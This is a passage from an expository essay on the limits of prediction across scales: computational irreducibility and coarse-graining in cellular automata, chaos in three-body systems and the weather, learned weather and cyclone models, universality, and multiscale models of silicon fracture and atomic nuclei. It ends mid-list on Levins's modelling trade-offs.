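Direct simulation is unnecessary when there is a shortcut. An astronomer can use a formula to find where a planet on a simple elliptical orbit will be in a thousand years, without calculating its position in the years between. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process *computationally irreducible* if it has no such shortcut. Finding its state after a million steps takes a million steps of computation or an equivalent amount of work.

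Wolfram argues in *Observer Theory* that irreducible processes are everywhere, including in gases. The molecules follow simple rules, but working out their motion takes more computation than any observer can do, so people call the motion random and measure the pressure. He adds that irreducible processes always contain "pockets" of reducibility, which make science possible. Nobody has proved that ordinary gases are irreducible, and Wolfram's case rests partly on a general principle he proposed.

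Wolfram's best-known examples are *cellular automata*. In the simplest kind, each cell in a row is black or white, and its next colour depends on its present colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible colourings, and a rule assigns black or white to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. One of them, Rule 110, can simulate any computer. Wolfram suspected from numerical experiments that most rules with complicated behaviour are irreducible.

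Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, replied that people rarely need to know every cell. They grouped the cells into blocks of *N* and replaced each block with a single summary cell. Let *A* be one step of the original rule, *B* one step of a new rule for the summaries, and *P* the operation that summarises the row. They searched for cases in which, for every starting row *x*,

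*P*(*A*ᴺ(*x*)) = *B*(*P*(*x*))

Running the original rule for *N* steps and then summarising gives the same result as summarising first and running the new rule once. Temperature is useful for predicting when water will boil because it meets an approximate version of this condition.

Rule 146 produces a pattern that looks random. Israeli and Goldenfeld used blocks of three cells and made a summary cell black only if all three were black. The summaries then follow rule 128, under which a cell stays black only if it and both its neighbours are black. This works because, under rule 146, three black cells in a row appear only where there were five in a row one step earlier. A solid black stretch therefore loses one cell at each end on every step, and anyone can predict that a stretch of 30 will be gone after 15 steps without computing the pattern around it.

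They found at least one such summary for 240 of the 256 rules, including examples of every kind of behaviour Wolfram had described. They found none for the other 16, rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirror-image or colour-swapped versions. They did not know whether these rules have no summary or whether the search needed more computing power.

Rule 110 was the only one of the 256 rules that they knew to be irreducible, and their simplest summary of it is nearly useless. The pattern white-black-white-black-white can occur in the starting row but never afterwards. The summary replaces each block of five cells with a single cell, which is black only if the block shows this pattern, so the summary turns entirely white after one step and stays white. It correctly predicts an irreducible process, but only by predicting that one pattern will never return.

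Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, later found a better example, an automaton with 14 colours that can also imitate any computer. After filling in the parts of its rule its designers had left open, they found a summary that tracks only three kinds of lasting structure. Numerical experiments also suggested that almost every automaton has some summary if the blocks are large enough, although many of these summaries could be as trivial as the one for rule 110.

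Israeli and Goldenfeld's results undermine the idea that irreducible details make a system unpredictable at every level. They do not refute Wolfram, who accepts that there are pockets of reducibility. Whether a summary is useful depends on what someone wants to know. Rule 184 is a simple model of traffic, in which a car moves forward if the space ahead is empty. Israeli and Goldenfeld summarised it by counting the cars in each pair of cells, which distinguishes empty road, flowing traffic and jams. That summary could help a driver decide when to leave, but it would not help someone track a particular car.

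## Prediction experiments with three-body systems and the weather

In a chaotic system, small errors in the starting data grow until a forecast is no better than knowing the system's long-run averages, even with a perfect model and unlimited computing power. The time this takes is called the *predictability horizon*. Researchers have estimated it for systems as different as trios of black holes and the weather.

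### How much time better data buy

Let δ be the error in the starting data. In simple chaos the error grows exponentially, so after a time *t* it is δe^(λ*t*), where λ, the *Lyapunov exponent*, measures how fast it grows. The forecast stays useful until the error reaches Δ, the largest error the forecaster can tolerate. Setting δe^(λ*t*) equal to Δ and solving for *t* gives the horizon:

*t* = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

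Better data extend a forecast only slightly, because its length grows with the logarithm of the measurement's precision. Suppose errors in an object's position double every day, so that λ is 0.69 per day, and the forecaster can tolerate an error of 1,000 kilometres. Knowing the starting position to within a kilometre gives a ten-day forecast. Measuring it ten times more precisely, to within 100 metres, adds only 3.3 days. A twenty-day forecast requires a precision of one metre, and a thirty-day forecast requires one millimetre.

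Under this formula, a forecaster who could keep improving the data could predict as far ahead as they liked, although each extra ten days in this example requires data a thousand times more accurate.

### Three black holes

Newton's law of gravitation gives a simple formula for the paths of two bodies, but a third body usually makes the motion chaotic. *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems and their irreversibility to the Planck length* (Boekholt, Portegies Zwart and Valtonen, 2020) cites an estimate that errors in the solar system grow by a factor of about 2.7 every five million years. Measuring the planets ten times more accurately would therefore extend a forecast of their orbits by about 12 million years. Three bodies of equal mass are much harder to predict. They typically interact closely until one escapes and leaves the other two orbiting each other.

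Boekholt and colleagues tested how accurately a computer must calculate to follow such a trio. Their program, Brutus, simulated three equal masses, initially at rest, until one escaped. It then reversed all the velocities and ran for the same length of time again. Because Newton's equations work equally well backwards, an exact calculation would return the bodies to where they started. If they ended up somewhere else, small numerical errors had grown so much that the calculation no longer described the original trio.

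The team ran this test on 1,212 starting arrangements, storing each number to about 300 decimal places and gradually tightening the error allowed in each step. At roughly the accuracy of ordinary computer arithmetic, about half the trios failed to return. Making the calculation ten times more accurate reduced the number of failures by only about 6 per cent. The results fit the formula

*f* ≈ 1.4 ε^0.029

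where *f* is the fraction of trios that fail and ε is the allowed error. The average run took about seven hours, and the longest took a month.

They then applied the formula to three black holes, each a million times as massive as the sun and about one parsec (3.3 light years) apart. The Planck length, 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres, is the scale at which physicists expect their present theories of space and gravity to break down. It is about 10⁻⁵¹ of a parsec. With ε set to that value, the formula gives a failure rate of about 5 per cent, which means that up to 5 per cent of such trios would need an accuracy finer than the Planck length.

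That figure applies only to trios with no overall rotation. In *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems II*, Boekholt and Portegies Zwart (2023) found that rotation made trios more chaotic. They had expected it to make them less so, since it tends to keep the bodies apart. Rotating trios usually lasted longer, and the most chaotic of the long-lived ones also magnified errors faster. For black holes whose motion initially balances their gravity, the unpredictable share rose to 30 per cent.

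For three dust grains a millimetre apart it was about 50 per cent. An error of one Planck length has to grow by a factor of only 10³² to reach the size of the dust system, compared with 10⁵¹ for the black holes. The model includes only Newtonian gravity, whereas real grains collide and carry electric charge.

Boekholt and colleagues call these trios "fundamentally unpredictable", but this does not refute determinism. In Newton's equations each starting arrangement leads to one outcome, and the reversal test depends on this. The simulations measure how precisely an observer would have to know the starting arrangement. They cannot show whether positions have exact values below the Planck length. Answering that would require a quantum theory of gravity, which physicists do not yet have.

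Other stars disturb the black holes' orbits by far more than the Planck length. Boekholt and Portegies Zwart calculate that a single sun-like star 1,000 parsecs away shifts the orbits by about 30 metres. An error of that size has to grow by a factor of only 10¹⁵ to become as large as the system, and this happens within the age of the universe in 49 to 77 per cent of trios, depending on their rotation. To predict these trios, a forecaster would also have to track the stars around them.

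### Lorenz's finite horizon

The atmosphere contains swirls of many sizes, from weather systems thousands of kilometres across to gusts that last for seconds. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz had found chaos in a model of rising and sinking air with only three variables. In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (1969), he argued that a fluid with many scales of motion could have a prediction horizon that no improvement in the data can extend. He called some deterministic fluids "observationally indistinguishable from indeterministic systems".

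His argument relies on small swirls changing faster than large ones. An error in a gust soon affects a nearby cloud, and then more slowly affects a storm. Let *T* be the time an error takes to spread from swirls 500 kilometres across to swirls 1,000 kilometres across. Spreading from 250 to 500 kilometres takes a shorter time, *rT*, where *r* is less than one. Spreading from 125 to 250 kilometres takes *r*²*T*, and so on. If the data are perfect except at vanishingly small sizes, the error reaches the 1,000-kilometre swirls after a time

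*T* + *rT* + *r*²*T* + *r*³*T* + … = *T*/(1 − *r*)

The sum has infinitely many terms but a finite total. In a common kind of turbulence, *r* is 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63, the ratio that appears in *Quantum Reality, Complex Numbers and the Meteorological Butterfly Effect*. If we take *T* to be five days for illustration, the total is 13.5 days. Perfect observations of everything larger than 125 kilometres would give a forecast of 10.1 days. Extending them down to 16 kilometres would give 12.7 days, and extending them down to 2 kilometres would give 13.3. In simple chaos, each tenfold improvement extends the forecast by the same amount, but here each one extends it by less than the one before.

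The result depends on how the energy of the motion is divided among swirls of different sizes. Seminar slides from the European weather centre, ECMWF (2017), give the condition. Let *k* be the number of waves that fit into a given distance, so a large *k* means small swirls. Suppose the energy at each *k* is proportional to *k*^(−*p*). The time an error takes to spread from one scale to the next is then proportional to *k*^(−(3−*p*)/2), and the sum of these times is finite only if *p* is less than 3. The ratio of 0.63 comes from *p* = 5/3. If *p* is 3, every scale adds the same time, and better data can extend the forecast indefinitely.

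According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection to Lorenz's calculation is that he used an equation for two-dimensional flow while emphasising results for *p* = 5/3. The general argument still holds as long as errors spread from small scales to larger ones and grow faster at smaller scales.

People use "butterfly effect" both for simple chaos and for Lorenz's stronger result, as *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (2026) explains. From here on, it means the stronger result. Lorenz originally used a sea gull, according to *Classical and Quantum Chaos from Foundations to Holography* (2026). The butterfly came from his colleague Philip Merilees, who titled one of Lorenz's talks while Lorenz was out of the country.

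Weather forecasts work even though errors in gusts multiply quickly, because an error in the speed of a gust can hardly grow much larger than the gust itself. Once the gust error reaches that size, the error in the large weather patterns grows at the slower pace of those patterns. *An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem* concludes that the Lyapunov exponent of the whole atmosphere may therefore be irrelevant to a forecast whose starting errors are not very small.

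*Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* (2019) lists theoretical estimates of the atmosphere's prediction horizon of 7, 10 and about 14 days. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) trace the familiar two-week limit to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and others, in which errors in an early computer model doubled every five days. They also cite recent simulations detailed enough to include storm clouds, in which errors stopped growing after 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 days in the tropics.

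Forecasts may fail for more ordinary reasons before they reach any such limit. Durran and Gingrich (2014) examined detailed simulations of two winter storms and found that the starting errors were greatest at the largest scales. They suggest that forecasts are often limited by mistakes about large weather patterns, not only by errors that spread up from the smallest swirls.

### Forecasts fitted to the known future

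Traditional weather models divide the atmosphere into boxes and use the equations of physics to update each box in small time steps. Learned weather models are neural networks, programs with millions of adjustable numbers, trained on about 40 years of reconstructed past weather. A network takes the state of the atmosphere at one time and calculates the state usually 6 or 24 hours later. Feeding that result back into the network produces a longer forecast. The best learned models now outperform the best physics-based ones on many standard measures and need far less computing.

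Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast, a learned weather model from Google DeepMind, to test whether better starting data could extend forecasts past the two-week limit. They ran a forecast from the weather recorded at a past time and compared it with the weather that followed. They calculated how a small change in each starting temperature, wind speed or humidity would alter the forecast's error, then adjusted the starting state to reduce that error. They repeated this hundreds of times, first fitting two days of weather, then five, then eight.

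The method cut the error at ten days by 86 per cent on average across 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020, and by at least 77 per cent in every case. Fitting more than 14 days required adjustments too fine for 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven significant digits, so the researchers switched to 64-bit numbers for 61 of the starting times and fitted 32 days of weather.

Vonich and Hakim scored these forecasts by correlating predicted departures from the seasonal average with actual ones. A correlation of 1 is perfect, and meteorologists usually call a forecast skilful if the correlation is at least 0.6. By that standard, the forecasts of large pressure patterns were skilful for 27.5 days, and they still showed some skill at 33 days. They conclude that the atmosphere is probably at least this predictable at large scales, and that small-scale errors may affect large weather patterns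 only weakly.

They found these starting states using the weather they were trying to predict, so no forecaster could have known them in time. A forecaster could know the average adjustment in advance, but applying it reduced the error by only 1 to 2 per cent. The longest forecasts also seem to require measuring the starting state to seven digits, which no weather instrument can do.

The adjustments also partly compensated for faults in GraphCast. Vonich and Hakim put the 732 adjusted states into Pangu-Weather, a learned model from Huawei. The largest average reduction in error was 21 per cent, at four days, compared with 62 per cent in GraphCast at the same lead time, and some forecasts got worse. Part of this difference may instead arise because Pangu-Weather starts from one snapshot of the atmosphere, while GraphCast uses two.

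Vonich and Hakim have good evidence that the procedure doesn't work only by exploiting quirks of the network, like those that let tiny changes to a picture make an image classifier mistake one object for another. On average, the adjustments strengthened the circulation in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Weather-balloon measurements independently suggest that the recorded data underestimate part of this circulation.

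### Learned models without the butterfly effect

GraphCast may also be the wrong kind of model for testing Lorenz's limit. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly winds drifted apart in groups of forecasts started from slightly different states. In a physics-based model from the German Weather Service, the smallest differences grew fastest, increasing by orders of magnitude within a day or two. In the learned models, differences of every size grew at the same steady rate, so these models are chaotic but lack the butterfly effect. Vonich and Hakim found similar behaviour in GraphCast, where differences double about once a day.

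Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained networks to run the weather backwards. One reconstructed past weather skilfully for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for its counterpart trained to forecast. The reconstruction should have been practically impossible, because friction and mixing continually smooth out small differences in the air, much as stirring hides where milk was poured into coffee. A reversed calculation has to magnify those differences again, and tiny errors grow rapidly with them.

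The researchers suspected that both oddities came from coarse-grained training data, which leave out small, fast motions. They tested this on a small artificial system that Lorenz designed, in which eight slow variables stand for large weather patterns and 256 fast ones, which change about ten times as quickly, stand for small-scale motion. Because they knew the system's exact equations, they could control how much detail each network received.

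The experiment used twelve networks of the same design, six trained to run forwards and six backwards. Half received all the variables and half only the slow ones. The networks took steps of different lengths, from the step used to solve the equations up to ten times that length.

The networks with only the slow variables and the longest steps behaved like learned weather models. They forecast well, ran backwards for a while and showed no butterfly effect. The networks with every variable and the shortest steps behaved more like the equations. Tiny errors grew very fast, and the backward runs blew up, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

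Every network makes small errors at each step. If it represents the fast variables, errors in them grow quickly and spread to the slow ones. A network without fast variables avoids this, and small errors in its slow variables grew about eight times more slowly than in the true system. Such a network must still account for the fast variables' influence on the slow ones, but it can learn their average effect from the data.

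Pangu-Weather gave a similar result for real weather. It consists of four networks, with steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. Its designers meant people to combine them so that a forecast takes as few steps as possible. Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each network on its own and found that forecasts were skilful for 9.3 days with 24-hour steps but only 2.0 days with 1-hour steps. The 1-hour network also magnified tiny differences much faster, in a way that resembled the butterfly effect.

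Another possible explanation for the drop is that the 1-hour network has to run 24 times for each day of weather, so its own mistakes have more chances to build up, and it can develop unphysical behaviour near the poles. Results from the artificial system suggest that short steps do not fully explain the result, because networks with only the slow variables still largely lacked the butterfly effect even at the shortest step. But Hassanzadeh and colleagues say they have not cleanly separated the 1-hour network's instabilities from what it learned about the atmosphere.

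Physics-based models usually improve with a finer grid, which seems to contradict these results. A coarse grid requires approximate rules for clouds and other small processes. These rules are a leading source of error, and a finer grid reduces the need for them. But each refinement improves large-scale forecasts less than the last, partly because the newly included small motions introduce fast-growing errors.

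Coarse-graining may also explain why learned models need so little data. A 1994 estimate put the records needed to forecast by finding a close match in past weather at about 10³⁰ years, while learned models use about 40 years. These models represent only a coarse version of the atmosphere, in which errors grow more slowly, and they learn a general rule instead of searching for a matching day.

These findings weaken Vonich and Hakim's conclusion. The version of GraphCast they used has a grid spacing of about 110 kilometres and takes six-hour steps, so it leaves out the motions that set the limit in Lorenz's argument. They reply that the forecasts matched the real atmosphere, which contains those motions. But the match isn't strong evidence, because they chose the starting states knowing the outcome.

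Two Earths that differ today only by the flap of a butterfly's wings could have completely different weather in a month. The fitting procedure might find an excellent starting state for each, but a forecaster today could not tell which to use. As Lorenz (1975) pointed out, if observations cannot show which starting state is the true one, we have no basis for saying which later state will follow. The month-long forecasts are therefore compatible with a two-week limit. Running the adjusted states in physics-based models, as Vonich and Hakim suggest, would be a better test.

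No coarse model could beat an exact one with exact data in the artificial system that Hassanzadeh and colleagues used, because solving the equations from the exact starting values gives the right answer by definition. With a perfect model and no starting error, δ is zero and the horizon is infinite. The networks trained on every variable did worse because they were imperfect copies of the system's equations.

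Even with only coarse measurements, someone with unlimited computing power could run an exact model from every detailed state that fits them and weight each result by how likely that state was. No coarse model using the same measurements could predict better on average. Coarse models have the advantage only when the detailed model contains errors or takes too long to run.

### A hurricane model with a coarse grid

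A hurricane's path depends on winds across a whole ocean, but its strength depends on heat and moisture near its core. Forecasters have therefore used coarse global models for the path and detailed local models for the strength. In August 2026, *Nature* published a paper on WeatherNext Cyclones, a learned model that predicts both. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that, for storms in 2023 and 2024, the model's three-day forecasts were on average as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. An improvement of that size had previously taken about a decade.

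DeepMind's model has also done well on storms whose outcome nobody yet knew. Lowry (2026) found in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that by early September the model had predicted that year's storm paths better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts.

WeatherNext Cyclones needs data only on a grid with 28-by-28-kilometre cells, which Google DeepMind says is 100 times coarser than the grids traditional models use. The company says it doesn't yet know why this is enough. Errors grow more slowly in coarse models, which could help explain why the model predicts cyclones' paths accurately. It is less clear that this explains its accurate predictions of their strength, because a grid this coarse blurs the storm's core.

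The training data may matter more for strength. The model also trained on records of nearly 5,000 past storms, so it could learn which large-scale conditions tend to produce strong ones. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) reports that learned models tend to underestimate storm strength. *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) describes a small additional model that recovered much of the missing skill for Typhoon Saola in 2023. The added model used only the coarse forecasts, so they must have contained useful information about the storm's strength.

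### Why averages last longer than details

WeatherNext Cyclones now produces 1,000 possible futures for each storm. If 200 of them bring hurricane-force winds to a town, forecasters can put the chance at about 20 per cent, even though they cannot tell which future will occur. They can test such estimates over many storms by checking whether about a fifth of the towns given a 20 per cent chance experienced those winds.

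Proportions can stay predictable after the details have become unpredictable. In Bricmont's example of repeatedly multiplying a number by ten, for almost every starting number, each digit from 0 to 9 turns up about a tenth of the time in the long run. A small error in the starting number replaces one sequence of digits with another that has the same proportions.

Boekholt and colleagues found something similar when they simulated three-body systems and calculated how long each one lasted, once with an allowed error of 10⁻⁶ and once with 10⁻⁷⁰. A system's lifetime could differ greatly between the two calculations, but the two sets of lifetimes were indistinguishable in a statistical test. An astronomer who wants to know how long such systems typically last can therefore use the less precise calculation, which takes less computing. Nobody has proved that this works in general, so astronomers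 rely on the cases they have checked.

Climate is the long-run statistics of weather, which depend on sunlight, greenhouse gases and other conditions that change slowly or follow the calendar. A forecaster in January cannot say whether it will rain in Paris on 14 July, but can say that the day will almost certainly be warmer than today. Beucler and colleagues say climate projection aims to estimate how these statistics change when the conditions change, not to predict the weather on a particular day decades ahead.

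Averages from past records are reliable only while the conditions that produced them last. Learned weather models can already do worse than physics-based ones on record-breaking extremes, and future greenhouse gas levels will take the atmosphere further outside the record. Beucler and colleagues therefore think it infeasible to learn the climate's response from observations alone. They want researchers to give learned climate models separate inputs for greenhouse gases and other influences, so that each can be varied alone, and to test the models on conditions outside their training data.

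## How scientists combine models made for different scales

Averages also make it possible to time a pan of water with one line of arithmetic. Heating a kilogram of water by one degree Celsius takes about 4,190 joules, a measured quantity called the specific heat capacity of water. A litre has a mass of about one kilogram, so heating it from 20 to 100 °C takes

4,190 × 80 ≈ 335,000 joules

A two-kilowatt burner supplies 2,000 joules per second. If no heat escapes, the water reaches boiling point in just under 170 seconds. A one-kilogram steel pan absorbs about another 40,000 joules, which adds 20 seconds.

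### Why the boiling calculation is so short

The calculation can ignore the molecules' paths because collisions conserve energy. When two molecules collide, one gains the energy the other loses, so nothing that happens inside the water changes its total energy. The total changes only when heat crosses the water's surface, and the burner's power gives the rate of heating.

The total energy must also determine the temperature, and it does because collisions soon spread the energy in the same statistical pattern, whichever molecules received it first. For *N* molecules that behave independently, chance departures from the average are about 1/√*N* of the total, which is less than one part in a trillion for a litre of water. All other properties of the molecules affect the temperature through the heat capacity, which changes by only about 1 per cent between 20 and 100 °C.

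The calculation goes wrong when it leaves out something that affects the boiling time. At an altitude of 3,000 metres, the air pressure is lower and water boils at about 90 °C, so the time falls to 147 seconds. If the pan leaks two grams a second, the burner has less and less water to heat, and the remaining water boils after about 142 seconds, when more than a quarter has leaked out. A cook can correct for either problem by adding one variable, pressure for the altitude or mass for the leak.

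Superheating is harder to correct for. Bubbles of vapour usually start at a scratch or a pocket of trapped air. In a very smooth cup in a microwave, water can pass 100 °C without boiling, then erupt when someone drops in a spoon. The energy calculation still gives the right temperature, but predicting when the water will boil requires knowing about microscopic flaws in the cup. Unlike an effective theory in particle physics, the formula doesn't include an estimate of where it will fail.

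### Why different materials obey the same equations

Conservation also explains why water, air and oil flow according to the same equations. Most patterns in the motion of molecules disappear after a few collisions, but mass, momentum and energy are conserved, so they can only move from place to place. The equations of fluid flow describe this movement. The molecules affect the result only through a few measured constants, such as density and viscosity (resistance to flow).

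For flows much slower than sound, even these constants matter only in one combination, the Reynolds number:

Re = ρ*vL*/η

Here ρ is the density, *v* the speed, *L* the size of the object in the flow and η the viscosity. Water passing a ball at one metre per second has the same Reynolds number as air passing it at 15 metres per second, so both make the same pattern of eddies. Engineers can therefore test a model submarine in a wind tunnel.

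Physicists call such independence from microscopic details *universality*. In *The Middle Way*, Laughlin, Pines and colleagues (2000) describe it as behaviour that stays the same when the underlying equations change slightly. It is most surprising at certain phase transitions.

If someone heats water in a strong sealed vessel, the liquid expands and the vapour above it becomes denser. At 374 °C and about 218 times atmospheric pressure, the two become identical. This is water's critical point. Just below the critical temperature *T*c, the difference in density between liquid and vapour is proportional to

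(*T*c − *T*)^0.326

Carbon dioxide and xenon have the same exponent, although their critical temperatures are only 31 and 17 °C. A magnet whose atoms can point only up or down along one axis also has this exponent, with the strength of its magnetism in place of the density difference. In all of them, getting ten times closer to the critical temperature roughly halves the density difference or the magnetism.

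Kenneth Wilson explained this in the early 1970s with a method called the *renormalization group*. A physicist replaces each small block of atoms with one averaged unit, works out how the new units affect one another, and repeats the process. Near a critical point, fluctuations occur at every size, from a few molecules to visible droplets, so each round of averaging gives a similar picture. Most differences between materials shrink with each round, so water and the magnet end up with the same description, which physicists call a fixed point.

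Some differences between materials still matter after averaging. The exponent depends on the number of spatial dimensions and on the ways the material can order itself. For example, a magnet whose atoms can point in any direction has an exponent of about 0.37. The critical temperature varies from one material to another, so physicists must measure it or calculate it from the material's details.

Universality is also hard to establish for objects of intermediate size. Laughlin and colleagues point out that the mathematical methods assume an almost infinite number of particles, whereas a protein has thousands of atoms. They see hints of similar principles in proteins. For example, chains of amino acids that look almost randomly related can all fold into the shape of myoglobin, a protein that stores oxygen in muscle. Evolution might explain this instead, and they leave the question open.

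### Anderson's case against rebuilding the world from its laws

Physicists usually discover a material's large-scale behaviour first and explain it afterwards. In *More Is Different*, Anderson (1972) argued that this order is to be expected. He accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that anyone could therefore reconstruct the universe from them. Chemistry obeys the laws of physics, and molecular biology obeys those of chemistry, but each science needs concepts that the one below it does not supply.

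His simplest example is ammonia, which has one nitrogen atom and three hydrogen atoms. Chemists describe it as a pyramid with the nitrogen at the top, which makes that end of the molecule negatively charged. But the laws of physics are the same for a pyramid and its mirror image. Quantum mechanics implies that a state that doesn't change over time must have this symmetry, so it cannot have a negative end. The nitrogen passes through the triangle of hydrogens and back, turning the pyramid inside out tens of billions of times a second, and only an equal mixture of the two pyramids stays the same.

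Larger molecules get stuck in one arrangement. Phosphorus trifluoride has the same shape as ammonia but heavier atoms, and in 1972 nobody had seen it turn inside out at a measurable rate. Sugar molecules, with about 40 atoms, never turn into their mirror images, and living things make only one of the two forms. In some crystals, reversing the direction of the charges would take longer than the age of the universe. Physicists say such objects have *broken* the symmetry, because each stays in one arrangement even though the laws allow both equally.

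A physicist who calculated the exact lowest-energy state of an isolated sugar molecule would get an equal superposition of its two mirror-image forms. To predict what chemists actually find in sugar, the physicist has to know that the molecule stays in one form. Anderson challenged readers to derive ammonia's behaviour from quantum mechanics without using the molecule's pyramid shape at any stage. Most programs that calculate the properties of molecules still start by holding the nuclei in fixed positions, which amounts to assuming a shape.

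The history of superconductivity also supports Anderson's view, because physicists knew all the laws they needed 30 years before anyone explained it. But he went too far in saying that a computer could reproduce such collective behaviour only by doing "two impossible things": solving a problem with infinitely many particles and applying the answer to a finite object. Physicists now routinely simulate systems of several sizes and extrapolate to find where a phase transition occurs, though they still have to decide which kind of order to look for.

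### Simulating a crack in silicon

Scientists often connect scales by passing results from one model to the next. *Spanning the Length Scales in Dynamic Simulation* (Abraham, Broughton and colleagues, 1998) describes how Enrico Clementi's group did this in the 1980s. The group started with a quantum-mechanical calculation for several water molecules. They fitted a simple force law to the results and used it to simulate many molecules, which gave the viscosity of water. They then put that viscosity into the equations of fluid flow and predicted how tides circulate in Buzzards Bay, Massachusetts.

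This works when the small scale affects the large one through a few constants. In a cracking solid, each scale affects the other. The pull on the whole object concentrates at the tip of the crack, where bonds break, and each break sends waves back through the object. Abraham and colleagues therefore ran three models at once to simulate a crack in a slab of silicon.

| Part of the slab | Model | Size | What scientists fitted beforehand |
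|---|---|---|---|
| Tip of the crack | Quantum mechanics of the bonding electrons, in a simplified form called tight binding | About 280 atoms | Electron energies, using more exact quantum calculations |
| Around the crack | Atoms that follow Newton's laws | 1,032,192 atoms | A force law, using measurements of silicon |
| Far from the crack | A continuous elastic solid | 516,096 points on a mesh | Stiffness and density |

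In *Spanning the continuum to quantum length scales in a dynamic simulation*, Abraham, Broughton and colleagues (1998) give the whole slab's size as about 11 million atoms, so the mesh replaced roughly ten million of them. The quantum part had to stay small because calculating the forces on its 280 atoms took 1.5 seconds per step on eight processors, while the million classical atoms took 1.8 seconds on 24.

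To join the continuous solid to the classical atoms, the team shrank the mesh until each mesh point at the boundary lined up with an atom. For interactions across the boundary, they gave half the weight to the elastic solid model and half to the atomic force law. They also ensured that all three models gave silicon the same stiffness under small strains.

The quantum region was harder to join. Cutting it out of the slab left atoms at its edge with unpaired bonds, so the edge would have behaved like a real surface. The team capped these bonds with invented atoms called "silogens". A silogen is like a silicon atom that can form only one bond, and the team set its properties so that no charge would flow to or from it. The silogens had exactly the same positions as classical atoms. Every ten steps, the program moved the quantum region to keep up with the crack.

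In *Conceptual Strategies and Inter-Theory Relations*, the philosopher Julia Bursten (2018) also discusses cracks of this kind. She distinguishes two ways of joining the models and traces the difference to the physics at each scale. In the silicon simulation, a mesh point could also serve as an atom, but an atom in the classical model has no electrons to share with its neighbour in the quantum model, so the team had to invent a substitute.

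When the team stretched the slab by about 1.5 per cent, the crack began to spread at both ends and soon reached 2,770 metres per second. Waves passed from the atoms into the continuous solid without visible reflection. Only one end of the crack had a quantum region, yet both ends moved almost identically. The team took this as evidence that the join was reliable.

It could equally have meant that the quantum region was making no difference, which turned out to be closer to the truth. In *Multiscale Simulations of Fracture in Silicon*, Bernstein (2004) reviewed the work, which he had helped carry out. The simulated cracks were blunt, with voids and disordered material near the tip. Spreading them took between 8 and 130 joules per square metre, compared with about 2.5 in careful experiments. Very different kinds of fracture can occur at similar speeds, so the simulated speed had looked right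 even though the fracture was wrong.

The joins between the models had worked, but the models themselves were too inaccurate. The classical force law produced an energy barrier that kept the crack from advancing until the load was so great that rows of atoms slipped and blunted the tip. In the quantum region, the team had used very rough approximations of the forces to save time.

Bernstein then used a more accurate quantum calculation for 1,000 to 2,000 atoms and treated about 50,000 surrounding atoms classically. The simulated crack left an atomically smooth surface and needed almost exactly the energy of the two new surfaces it created, in good agreement with experiment. This version no longer had a well-defined total energy, so the researchers had to check by trial that it remained stable.

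It also left out the model of the solid as a continuous material. If each femtosecond of simulated time takes 100 seconds to calculate, a week of computing covers six picoseconds. Sound travels about 24 nanometres through silicon in that time, so a simulation of a slab that size doesn't need to model the material beyond it.

### Two contradictory models of the nucleus

The three models of silicon at least gave the same stiffness for it, but nuclear physicists have kept two models that start from opposite assumptions about how protons and neutrons move.

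The liquid-drop model, from the 1930s, treats the nucleus as a drop of electrically charged fluid in which each particle interacts strongly with its neighbours. For a nucleus with *A* particles, *Z* of them protons, the energy needed to pull it apart is approximately

*B* = *a*₁*A* − *a*₂*A*^(2/3) − *a*₃*Z*²/*A*^(1/3) − *a*₄(*A* − 2*Z*)²/*A*

The four terms in the liquid-drop model represent the attraction between neighbouring protons and neutrons, the missing neighbours at the surface, the electrical repulsion between protons, and the reduction in binding energy when the numbers of protons and neutrons are unequal. Physicists fit the four constants to measured nuclei. The model also gives a simple picture of fission, in which the drop stretches until repulsion overcomes surface tension and splits it.

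In the shell model, which Maria Goeppert Mayer and Hans Jensen developed in the late 1940s, each proton or neutron moves almost freely in its own orbit, under a smooth average force from all the others. The orbits form groups, or shells, much like those of electrons in atoms. Shells are full at 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126 protons or neutrons, and nuclei with full shells are unusually stable. Lead-208 has full shells of both protons and neutrons, with 82 protons and 126 neutrons. With a common choice of constants, the liquid-drop formula gives it a binding energy about 12 million electronvolts below the measured value of 1,636 million.

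The two pictures cannot both be literally true, because particles that constantly jostle their neighbours cannot also orbit almost undisturbed. Quantum mechanics removes much of the conflict. Two protons, or two neutrons, cannot occupy the same state, and in a nucleus most of the states that a collision could knock them into are already full. The particles therefore collide far less often than they would in an ordinary liquid, even though they interact strongly.

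Physicists have since combined the models. In the 1950s, Aage Bohr and Ben Mottelson described how particles in shells can pull the whole nucleus into the shape of a rugby ball, and how the deformed nucleus then rotates. In 1967, Vilen Strutinsky calculated binding energies by starting with the liquid-drop energy and adding a correction for the shells. Physicists still use the simpler models. For example, they can estimate the energy released when uranium splits from the drop formula, without calculating any orbits.

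### Levins on generality, realism and precision

In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, the ecologist Richard Levins (1966) argued that scientists will always need several models of a complex system. He began with what he called the "naive, brute force approach" to modeling a community of species. This might require a hundred equations with hundreds of constants, some of which would each take a lifetime to measure. The computers of the day could not solve the equations, and an exact solution would be too complicated for anyone to understand.

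Biologists therefore simplify. They would like a model that is general, realistic and precise, but Levins thought they had to give up some of one quality to get more of the others:

- Fishery biologists gave up generality. They measured what mattered for one species over a short period and made numerical forecasts for that case.
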